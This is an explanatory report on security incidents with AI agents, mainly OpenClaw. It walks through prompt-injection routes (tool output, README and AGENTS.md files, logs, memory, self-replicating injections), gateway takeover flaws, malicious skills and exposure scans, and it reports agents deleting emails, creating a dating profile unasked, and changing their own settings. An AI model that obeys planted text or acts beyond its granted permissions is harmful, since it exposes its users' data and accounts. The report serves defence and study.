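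Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) report that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, though the OECD text is an AI-generated summary. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent tried to delete them. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the researcher Kate Crawford spoke of the "entire inbox" at a trade fair in Barcelona the following week. Yue's posts, as Windows Central quotes them, give no number.

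The cause is also less certain than many retellings suggest. Yue herself blamed the lost instruction, and that explanation fits how harnesses shorten long conversations. But she added that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and had not yet worked out whether she had missed one.

Either explanation is a reason to give the agent read-only access. Yue wanted suggestions, which required permission to read her mail, but the agent also had permission to delete it. With read-only access, it could not have removed a message even if it had lost every instruction she gave. Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a rule in its memory that it must get approval first. That rule is also just text for the model to read, so it could fail in the same way as her original instruction.

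Unclear requests can also cause damage. Jin and colleagues cite a security audit by Chen and colleagues in which OpenClaw acted unsafely in every test with an ambiguous request. The audit had 34 test cases in six categories, so this result probably comes from only a few tests. Jin and colleagues also describe how an early misreading can grow as the agent bases further steps on it.

According to an AFP report carried in The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do and told his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms. Without being asked, the agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening candidates. Luo said the profile did not show who he really was.

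Unlike Yue's agent, Luo's may not have broken any instruction, since a dating site is a platform. A person would probably have asked before signing a friend up for a dating site. The harm was small and Luo could delete the profile, but other users had no reason to doubt that he had approved it. An agent with the same loose instruction and a payment card could have signed him up for something more expensive.

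AFP also found a popular profile on the site that used a Malaysian model's photographs without her consent. This case is weaker evidence of an agent acting on its own, because an academic AFP consulted thought a person had probably connected an agent to a fake account.

David Krueger of the University of Montreal told AFP that it can be hard to tell whether an agent misbehaved because of its design or because its user told it to. In Luo's case, the dating site's records probably could not settle the question, since they would show only that an agent acted for him. An investigator would need the agent's transcript, including Luo's instruction and every tool call that followed.

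## Hidden instructions in files, messages and web pages

Nobody was trying to mislead Yue's agent or Luo's, but an attacker can often make an agent do damage just by putting text where the agent will read it. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this attack. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the agent as a user would. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the instruction in a web page, an email or a code repository, and the agent reads it while working for somebody else.

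### From a stranger's text to an action

Zhang and colleagues give an example with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. A developer asks it to fix a bug and then check the new code with a security scanner, which runs on an MCP server that an attacker secretly controls. For a while the scanner returns ordinary warnings, which gains the developer's trust. Then one result contains a request to read a secret file and send its contents to a web address before continuing the task.

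The harness adds this result to the prompt, as it does with any tool output. If the model treats the request as part of its task, it calls tools to read the file and then open the web address. The harness runs both calls with the permissions it inherited from the developer, so the attacker doesn't need to guess a password or break into the machine.

Gemini CLI did not follow this blunt version of the request, and Zhang and colleagues credit Google's training against prompt injection. An attacker therefore usually has to make the request look like part of the agent's task.

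A web page can contain instructions that the agent reads but the developer doesn't see. Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents for businesses, tested such a page in Cursor's built-in browser. The developer saw a harmless-looking setup button, but the agent also read a command hidden behind it and asked to run it, which the developer could approve just by pressing Enter. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), the attack did not work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on October 1.

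### Why filters struggle

Programmers dealt with a similar problem long before language models. In SQL injection, a visitor types part of a database command into a website's search box, and a badly written site passes it to the database as part of its own command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

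Language models do not enforce a separation between a user's request and a tool's output, and attackers can forge the labels that a harness puts on tool output. Wang and colleagues cite research by Deng and colleagues in which outside text imitated the markers that separate the two.

Filtering out suspicious text is also difficult because developers often want the agent to follow a stranger's instructions. A project's README file, the introductory document for its code, usually lists the commands for installing it. A developer who asks an agent to set up the project expects the agent to run them. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes a study in which researchers added a harmful step to README files that looked like normal setup, such as synchronising files. Agents sent private data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases.

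*A README File Told My AI Agent to Leak My Secrets*, a post on a programmers' site, describes a study that used 500 README files and agents running on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models. According to the post, none of 15 human reviewers spotted the harmful step. To catch it, a filter would have needed information showing that this project had no reason to upload anything.

Agents sometimes follow harmful instructions that no attacker wrote. Researchers found 120 company websites whose documentation for agents referred to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. They registered some of the names and supplied test packages that notified them when installed. Within an hour, they received a notification from inside a Fortune 500 company, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. An attacker could have registered the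 same names, so this risk exists even without prompt injection.

### Text in OpenClaw's own logs

Outside text can also reach an agent through logs, the running record of connections and errors that a program keeps for troubleshooting. OpenClaw users sometimes ask the agent to read its logs and find out what has gone wrong. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that when a connection closed early, the gateway copied details supplied by the connecting program into these logs without checking them. The sender did not need a password and could insert almost 15,000 characters, enough for several pages of instructions.

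An attacker would still have needed to reach the gateway, which by default accepts connections only from its own machine. The attack would then have worked only if the owner asked the agent for help with a problem, the agent read the part of the log containing the planted text, and the model treated that text as an instruction.

In Eye Security's own tests, the model did not reliably follow the planted text. In one, the agent noticed the text and warned of a possible prompt injection. The company, which sells security monitoring, still thought the flaw was worth fixing because a determined attacker could try other wordings. That seems reasonable, but the tests showed only that outsiders could get text to the model.

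OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13, released on February 14, according to The Hacker News (2026). Eye Security published its findings three days later. GitHub's advisory, *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026), explains that earlier versions neither neutralised the text nor limited its length. A length limit helps somewhat, but a harmful instruction can fit into one sentence.

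Eye Security also recommended not giving agents any raw logs that contain text from outsiders. This would address more than the one flaw, because outsiders can write to many other records, including error reports and the names of uploaded files. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, explains that logs were once used only for diagnosis, but an agent may now base its next action on them.

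### A Markdown file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The instruction to install it came from a planted text file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. Forever reported the case on October 22, 2026, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026).

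The file was named AGENTS.md and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Developers put a file of that name in a project folder to tell coding agents how to build or test the project. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that agents trust such files by design. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

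A website can save a file to Downloads without the user's approval. Operating systems ask before they run a downloaded program, but this check does not apply to text files. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever assumes a website placed the file, although it could not establish how the file arrived. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* says the news site Bleeping Computer checked a demonstration in which a web page saved a harmless file without approval.

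When Forever repeated the attack, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package before it started on the user's task. This happened in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, also ran the attacker's command. Deleting the file would not have undone the change.

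Claude Code was harder to mislead. Forever wrote a different file for it, which led it to send its requests to the researchers' server instead of to Anthropic in about half of the attempts. The requests contained the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to get into the account. Help Net Security doesn't report the number of attempts for either product, so it is hard to judge how precise the two rates are.

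Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. This excuses the companies too easily. Browsers on Windows and macOS normally mark files downloaded from the internet, and a harness could check for that mark before loading an instruction file. It could also refuse to treat Downloads as a project folder.

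In an earlier, related report, NVIDIA researchers showed that a malicious software library could write its own AGENTS.md file. OpenAI replied that this added little to the existing risk from a compromised library. That is a fair answer when the attacker's code is already running on the machine, but it doesn't cover a website that has only saved a text file there.

About half of Forever's customers run an agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times, according to Clubic. These customers pay for agent monitoring and probably use agents more than most companies do, so the share among all developers may be lower.

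Users can follow most of Forever's advice without buying anything. They should start agents in a different folder, read any AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file they did not write, and check the agent's settings for servers they did not add. Anyone who finds a planted file should also replace the login token, since an attacker may already have a copy.

### Instructions that wait in memory

An agent's memory can carry an attack into later sessions, as the changed settings did in the Downloads case. For example, on Monday an OpenClaw agent might summarise a web page that includes a false statement about where the owner wants invoices sent. The agent has no invoice to send that day, but it saves the statement as one of the owner's preferences. On Thursday the owner asks it to send an invoice. The harness loaded the memory file at the start of the session, so the false address is in the model's context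 along with the owner's real preferences.

On Monday the statement was part of a web page, and the harness could label it as web content. By Thursday it is in the agent's own notes, and the model may have no way of telling where it came from. An owner who looked only through Thursday's messages would find nothing wrong.

OpenClaw's filter for long-term memory might catch the false statement on Monday, while its source is still known. If the filter misses it, the owner would have to find it by reading the memory file. Zhang and colleagues tested only attacks within a single session, so their success rates do not cover attacks delayed in this way.

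An injection may also copy itself. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for finding attacks, produced injections that led agents to repeat the same text in their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the finding on September 25 and compared it to a computer worm. The agents worked in a simulation, and OpenAI saw no effect outside it.

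### Measured success rates

Published attack success rates range from under 1% to 100%. Much of the difference comes from how hard the attacker tries, but the defence also matters. Developers often use adversarial training, in which they attack a model with an automated tool and retrain it on the attacks that worked. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology examined this method in *PIPETTE* (2026). The table shows their results alongside those of the OpenClaw tests by Zhang and colleagues.

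| Study | Model | Defence | Cases | Cases in which an attack worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Kimi-K2.5 in OpenClaw | The model's own training | 10 malicious skills | 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | The model's own training | 10 malicious skills | 9 |
| *PIPETTE* | Qwen3-4B | Retraining on 7,132 attacks from one tool | 40 tasks | 19 |
| *PIPETTE* | Qwen3-4B | Retraining on 4,282 attacks from another tool | 40 tasks | 11 |
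| *PIPETTE* | Three models | The researchers' own training method | 40 tasks | Up to 4 |

Zhang and colleagues' program, VeriGrey, rewrites an attack repeatedly, using the agent's tool calls as a sign of whether each new wording is closer to working. It also rewrites the attack to make the harmful step look necessary for the user's task. The OpenClaw results count the skills for which the program found at least one working version, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The instructions were also inside skills, which puts an attacker in a better position than sending an email would. With only ten cases, nine successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

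VeriGrey was also 33% more effective at finding weaknesses than a method without access to the tool calls. That comparison used the model GPT-4.1 and AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks.

The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers began with two existing attack tools and 560 practice tasks. PISmith's attacks succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer's on 33.39%, so PISmith supplied far more attacks for training. The researchers retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on each tool's attacks, then tested both copies against three attacks that neither had been trained on. The table shows results for the most successful of the three. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that the copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack, and that this happened in three of the four setups.

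The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. A tool tends to reword tricks that have already worked, so the model trains on thousands of versions of a few attacks. But the two collections came from different tools, so the study does not show that adding attacks to a given collection makes an agent weaker. It is better evidence that the number of attacks a vendor used in training is a poor measure of protection. Simple attacks had also already succeeded on the 40 tasks against the untrained model, so attack success rates on ordinary tasks should be lower.

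The researchers' own method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 4 of the 40 difficult tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after the training, compared with 61.86% before, so it had not become overcautious.

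PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, stopped slightly more attacks in one test. But the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, because the detector also discarded information the agent needed. An attacker could therefore keep the agent from using a document by adding suspicious text to it.

Other studies find that defences do much worse when the attacker can adapt. *AutoPI* (2026) cites tests of twelve defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the attacker adapted, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the twelve. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

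In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that fixed attacks had stopped being a useful test by mid-2025 and that human testers may be nearing the same point, especially with Google's own Gemini models. Yet a more capable attacker, itself an AI agent, could reliably get models to follow instructions in tool output, including models that had seemed robust in public tests. The researchers gave the attacker harmless goals, so that a model could not pass just by recognising a dangerous request. This is a good test of whether a model takes an instruction's source into account, but models might refuse more often if the action were harmful.

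Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested direct attacks on 15 models without any agent software. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the attacks succeeded more often in a conversation than with a single prompt for 12 of the models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 3.6% to 16.2%. These figures do not apply directly to hidden text, because an attacker who puts it in a web page usually can't see the model's refusal and reply to it.

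### Repeated exposure

Even a low success rate can add up over many attempts. If an injection succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of another, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. It passes 50% at 69 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, the figure for 100 attempts falls to about 10%. Only texts that contain an injection count as attempts, so ordinary emails the agent reads don't add to the total.

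Real exposures are not independent, because a model that has ignored a text once will probably ignore it again. Suppose that one text in ten works 10% of the time and the other nine never work. A text picked at random then has a 1% chance of working on a single attempt, but an attacker who sends that same text 100 times has only about a 10% chance of succeeding, because nine texts in ten never work.

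Users as a group can be worse off when the same attack works on many agents than when agents fail independently. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, planted instructions in a software library, and that the instructions worked unchanged on four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An attacker with such a text can use it against many people at once, and switching to another supplier may not help.

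Attackers can also learn from their failures, which raises p from one attempt to the next, so the 63% figure may be too low for an attacker who rewrites the text between attempts. It may be too high for one who keeps sending the same text. After one success, the attacker may not need to try again if the attack added an instruction to the agent's memory or a new server to its settings.

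## Attacks on the agent's control interface

A planted instruction works only if the model follows it, but an attacker who can command OpenClaw's gateway doesn't have to trick the model, because the gateway treats the attacker's requests as the owner's. Wang and colleagues list authentication and access control among the gateway's functions, so anyone who gets past the gateway has passed the main check on who may instruct the agent.

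According to Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, someone with full access to the gateway in February 2026 could send the agent requests, read its past conversations, rewrite its memory files, schedule jobs and post in the owner's chat channels. The gateway hid passwords and keys when it displayed its configuration, but an intruder could ask the agent to look for them in the owner's files or messages. If the model refused, the intruder could change the settings to use a different one. Commands to a connected phone or computer didn't have to go through the model, although the device's own security settings still applied.

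### Why a web page can reach a local program

By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only through localhost, the address a computer uses to connect to itself, so other computers cannot connect to it. But the developer's browser runs on the same computer, and it runs scripts from the sites the developer visits. A connection from one of those scripts reaches the gateway from the same machine as a connection from OpenClaw's own command-line program.

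Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading data from another site, or from a program on localhost, unless the other side permits it. This rule does not cover the WebSockets that the gateway uses, which are connections that stay open so that both ends can send messages at any time. The browser identifies the site the script came from, but the receiving program must decide whether to accept the connection. Luz reports that in early 2026, Chrome, Edge and most Firefox configurations let secure web pages open WebSocket connections to localhost, while Safari blocked them.

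A new phone or program must supply the gateway's password or token (a long random string) before the owner approves it. The gateway skipped this approval, called device pairing, for connections from its own machine.

### ClawJacked

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a web page could take over a developer's agent if the developer simply visited the page. Oasis, which sells software for controlling agents' access, named the attack ClawJacked. It depended on three decisions by OpenClaw's developers that each made sense for OpenClaw's own programs but not for a browser.

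The gateway checked which site a connection came from only if the connecting program identified itself as the web dashboard or the chat widget. The developers had exempted the command-line program and the phone apps because these do not run in a browser. However, the gateway relied on programs to identify themselves correctly, so a script on a web page could identify itself as one of the exempt programs.

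The script still needed the password. The gateway normally locked users out for five minutes after ten attempts in a minute, but local connections were also exempt from this limit. In Oasis's tests, a web page made more than 300 guesses a second, enough to try 10,000 likely passwords in about 30 seconds. Under the limit, the same list would have taken more than three days, and the developer would have had to keep the page open throughout. After a correct guess, the script registered as a new device, which the gateway approved automatically.

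The attack required a browser that allowed the connection and a password that someone could guess, so Oasis's claim that any website could carry it out is too broad. At 300 guesses a second, trying every combination of eight random lowercase letters would take about 22 years, and tokens are longer than eight characters. The project's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), calls the flaw "serious, but conditional" because the attacker must get the user to open a malicious page and guess the password.

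OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in less than 24 hours. All versions up to 2026.2.24 were vulnerable, and version 2026.2.25 came out on February 26, according to The Hacker News. The security company Miggo published a copy of the advisory, which lists three changes, one for each mistake. The gateway now checks which site browser connections in general come from, limits password guesses over those connections even on localhost, and no longer pairs them silently unless they come from its own dashboard.

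Oasis published its technical account on the day of the release, so anyone who did not update immediately was running software with a publicly documented flaw. There is no sign that criminals exploited it. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32025* includes data from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". But the vulnerable gateways did not log failed local guesses, so victims would have had little evidence of an attack.

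### The stolen token

Four weeks earlier, OpenClaw's developers had fixed another flaw that let a web page take control. The flaw, publicly recorded as CVE-2026-25253, was in the web dashboard, which stores the gateway token in the browser. A link to the dashboard could include a gateway address, and the dashboard would connect to that address without asking and send it the token. An attacker could therefore get the token by putting their own server's address in the link.

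GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. The attacker had to get the user to click a prepared link or visit a malicious site, but did not have to guess a password. The Hacker News (2026) dates the fixed version to January 30.

An attacker with a stolen token could use the victim's browser to reach a gateway that accepts only local connections, as in ClawJacked. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a single visit to a web page was enough to steal the token, connect to the local gateway and run a command on the computer. depthfirst sells software that searches code for such flaws.

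In the demonstration, the attacker also turned off approval prompts and moved commands out of the sandbox. The token carried the owner's permissions, which include changing both settings through the gateway, so the attacker did not need a flaw in either safeguard. Enabling both beforehand would have given the owner no extra protection. Limits that the operating system applies to OpenClaw's user account would have remained in force, since the gateway cannot change them.

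The fix added a confirmation step before the dashboard connects to a new gateway. This stopped the token from leaking, but depthfirst had also reported that the gateway accepted WebSocket connections from any site. When Oasis examined the gateway in February, it checked the originating site only for connections from the dashboard and the chat widget, which left the opening that ClawJacked used. The fix also did not invalidate stolen tokens, so depthfirst advises users who suspect a leak to replace theirs.

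A third flaw came from the same trust in local connections. OpenClaw had a browser extension that let the agent work in the user's browser. Websites could connect to the extension's local relay without a token, steal session cookies and run code in other tabs. OSV's *CVE-2026-28458* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, lists the affected versions as 2026.1.20 up to, but not including, 2026.2.1, which fixed the flaw. The flaw affected only users who had installed and enabled the extension.

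### Claw Chain

Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) describes four flaws that helped an attacker who already had some control over an agent, for example through prompt injection or a malicious plugin, to gain more. The flaws did not give a web page a direct route to the gateway. Cyera, which sells data security software, reported them to the project in April and published them on May 15.

| Flaw | What it allowed | What the attacker needed first |
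| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-44112 | Writing files outside the sandbox | Code running in the sandbox |
| CVE-2026-44113 | Reading files outside the sandbox | Code running in the sandbox |
| CVE-2026-44115 | Reading keys and tokens held in the program's settings while it runs | A way to submit a command that looked safe |
| CVE-2026-44118 | Using the owner's permissions on the gateway | A program on the same machine with a valid access token |

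The first two flaws affected OpenShell, one of the sandboxes OpenClaw can use. The software checked that a file was inside the permitted folder before opening it, but between those steps an attacker could replace the file with a link to one elsewhere on the computer. According to the advisory text carried by Corgea, a code security company, the corrected version follows links to their real destination before writing and rejects unsafe ones. The flaws affected only people who had turned on that sandbox, but users who kept the default setting were no safer, because they had no sandbox at all.

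CVE-2026-44118 most closely resembles the earlier attacks. The gateway accepted a connecting program's claim to be acting for the owner without checking it against the login. An attacker could therefore change the gateway's configuration and schedule jobs, even with an access token that was meant to allow less.

The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* reports that version 2026.4.22 fixed all four flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) and its entry for the file-reading flaw, *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026), both list earlier versions as affected. Severity ratings for the file-writing flaw range from 5.3 out of 10 in the project's advisory, as listed in OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), to 9.6 from Cyera. Cyera dates the fixes to April 23. Users therefore had about three weeks to update before Cyera published, whereas Oasis had given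 them no time.

### How many gateways are reachable from the internet

Some owners let their gateway accept connections from other computers, often because it runs on a rented server. Several companies have scanned the internet for such gateways. Censys published the first large count in *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gives a count from Bitsight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports one from SecurityScorecard, which SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) dates to February 9. All three companies sell information about security risks. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) gives a later SecurityScorecard count, and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals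 That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a later Censys count. Cyera cites Shodan and ZoomEye, two search engines for internet-connected devices.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the data | Instances | What the count covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last week of January | Censys | About 1,000, rising to 21,639 | Control pages with an old project name in the title |
| January 27 to February 8 | Bitsight | More than 30,000 | Instances seen at any time in 13 days |
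| February 9 | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Instances at 28,663 internet addresses |
| By February 12 | SecurityScorecard | More than 135,000 | Internet-facing instances |
| March 31 | Censys | 63,070 | Instances that answered that day |
| May | Shodan | About 65,000 | Publicly accessible instances |
| May | ZoomEye | About 180,000 | Publicly accessible instances |

The rise in January probably reflects real growth, because Censys compared its own data over less than a week, when OpenClaw was becoming famous. The February jump, to 135,000 from counts reported the same day, more likely came from a scan that was still finding servers already there, since 95,000 people are unlikely to have opened their gateways within hours. Constantinescu, who writes for the security company Bitdefender, however, describes it as a sharp rise and takes it as evidence of alarming expansion.

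The counts depend heavily on the method, and in May ZoomEye found almost three times as many instances as Shodan. Scanners can differ in how they recognise OpenClaw and how long they keep listing a server that has stopped responding. A count over two weeks may include a server twice if its address changes. SecurityScorecard's total would have been 29% lower if it had counted addresses. Censys may have missed instances because it searched only for the names Moltbot and Clawdbot. It also notes that many owners reportedly used Cloudflare's tunnelling service, which hides the server from such a search.

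The website Claw Times repeats a count of almost half a million instances, which an executive at the security company Cato Networks read from a live Censys search during an interview. This count deserves little weight because it is nearly eight times the number that Censys confirmed as live on March 31.

Reachable gateways are also not necessarily open, and most of the instances Censys found still required a token. *OpenClaw security 101* (Sergey, 2026) reports that scans in late January found hundreds of exposed instances, eight of which had no authentication. SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the deployments it observed, roughly 25,000, as vulnerable but linked only 1,493 to known vulnerabilities, so it must have used two different definitions. It also linked 549 instances to earlier breaches, but this does not show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

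Some gateways that seemed protected may not have been. Owners often run the gateway on the same machine as a reverse proxy, a program that receives internet traffic and forwards it. Sergey explains that the gateway could then treat internet visitors as local users and let them in without authentication. Sergey's employer, Adversa AI, publishes a security tool for OpenClaw.

These counts do not measure how many people ClawJacked could have affected. They exclude laptops with the default settings, whose owners could still have lost control of the agent by visiting a web page. For owners who need remote access, Censys cites the project's advice to use an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that requires a login to the machine and keeps the gateway closed to the internet.

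### Claude Code as a remote-control tool

An attacker who has broken into a computer can keep control of it through an agent installed there. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) reports a laboratory test of such an attack by Darktrace, which sells threat detection. The researchers assumed the attacker had compromised a developer's machine and found an Anthropic API key there. They did not exploit a flaw in Claude Code or Anthropic's platform, and Darktrace has not seen a real attack of this kind.

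Anthropic's platform can store text for agents to use in later sessions. The researchers put nine tasks in this storage for an agent on a simulated company network. Claude Code, running on the compromised machine with its approval prompts turned off, carried them out and wrote back the results. It explored the network, found a password, worked out whose account it opened and sent out a 1 GB file. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, says the model did not refuse.

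A conventional remote-control program usually has to contact the attacker's own server, and a company can block that address. In the test, all the tasks and stolen data passed through the Anthropic address that Claude Code needs, so blocking it would also stop developers from using Claude Code. Darktrace therefore recommends monitoring for unusual behaviour, such as an agent that suddenly sends out far more data than before, though it also sells this kind of monitoring.

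A standard key for Anthropic's services gave access to the text storage, but credentials issued through OAuth, which lets a program act for a logged-in user without holding the password, did not. Bazalgette recommends OAuth where possible and otherwise short-lived keys with few permissions. An attacker could also take over an OAuth session, though Bazalgette considers that harder. Removing Claude Code after such an attack would not be enough, because the intruder already controlled the machine before using the agent.

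## Malicious skills in public registries

Between January 27 and February 2, 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of skills to ClawHub that led OpenClaw users to install infostealers. The attackers did not need to find a flaw in OpenClaw because users installed the skills themselves. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) found no evidence that anyone was scanning the registry's skills for malware.

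### From upload to theft

That report, by the vulnerability researcher Paul McCarty, describes two waves of uploads. The first, from January 27 to 29, consisted of 28 skills, most of them disguised as tools for cryptocurrency trading. In the second, which began on January 31, an account named hightower6eu repeatedly uploaded the same few skills, each time with a different random ending on the name. The account published 28 copies of an "auto-updater".

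The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for or mistype. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube tools, and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own command-line program in the campaign. Koi sells software that lets companies control what their employees install. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that one imitation of the ClawHub program had nearly 100 installations and was still online after the original fake disappeared on February 3.

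The skills came with professional-looking documentation, sometimes more than 500 lines long. According to the documentation, the skill would not work until the user installed another program. Windows users had to download an archive and run the program inside it, while Mac users had to copy a command from a web page into the Terminal. McCarty compares this to ClickFix, a common trick in which victims install malware thinking they are fixing or setting something up.

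*From magic to malware* (Meller, 2026) traces these steps for a Twitter skill that was then the most downloaded on ClawHub. The link to the supposed prerequisite led to a page with a command that fetched a script. The script downloaded and started the malware and bypassed macOS's check on downloaded programs. Meller, who writes for the password-manager company 1Password, points out that an agent with permission to run commands could do all this itself. An agent without that permission could still tell its user that this was the standard way to install the skill.

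Koi identified the Mac malware as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, so the attackers didn't have to write their own. The malware takes saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, Telegram sessions and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. McCarty thought a related file was probably a new strain of a different infostealer, NovaStealer. Victims have to replace the same passwords and keys in either case.

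It is unclear how many people lost anything. McCarty counted almost 7,000 downloads of skills from the hightower6eu account, about 20 per skill. A download infected a computer only if the user or agent then followed the instructions.

McCarty contacted the project several times, and Steinberger eventually replied that he had too much to do to deal with the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026). ClawHub deleted some of the accounts, but most of the skills were still available in the project's public GitHub repository on February 3. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that within days Steinberger announced that VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service, would scan every skill on ClawHub.

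Attackers were still using the false prerequisite after the first campaign. Unit 42 found it in two skills from May 17 that posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for following financial markets. These skills used a new server and a different infostealer, so blocking only the addresses from February would not have stopped them.

### Why the skill file can look harmless

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examines "Yahoo Finance", one of hightower6eu's skills. No antivirus program flagged it, because these programs mostly look for harmful code and the skill's archive contained almost no code. Its instructions told users to install something from other websites, which hosted the malware. When VirusTotal followed the Mac instructions to the end, 16 antivirus programs flagged the file it found.

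Because the malware was hosted elsewhere, the attackers could also replace it without editing the published skill, according to Unit 42. A clean scan of the skill file therefore gave no assurance about what a user would download later. The Windows program was in a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners often cannot open.

Some attackers then moved the installation instructions out of the skill as well, so the skill only had to send people to a website. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* (2026) describes one such website, which was polished and claimed to offer OpenClaw's official command-line program.

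A person reading the skill had a better chance of noticing the harmful instructions, many of which McCarty found in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. He lists warning signs including encoded commands, password-protected archives, and urgent notices about a "required" program. A skill that looks up share prices has no obvious need for any of these. But developers are used to installing prerequisites, and many probably wouldn't read the file before asking the agent to use the skill.

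A few skills contained the harmful code themselves. Koi found two working search tools for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, with a backdoor about 180 lines into the code. The backdoor gave the attacker control of the computer when the user searched for a market. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent out the file where OpenClaw kept its access keys. Someone who read only the skills' instructions would have missed the harmful code, but a code scanner could have found it.

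Most skills contain little code for a scanner to check. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills from two other catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and found that 88.5% contained no scripts.

### How a skill's text gains the owner's authority

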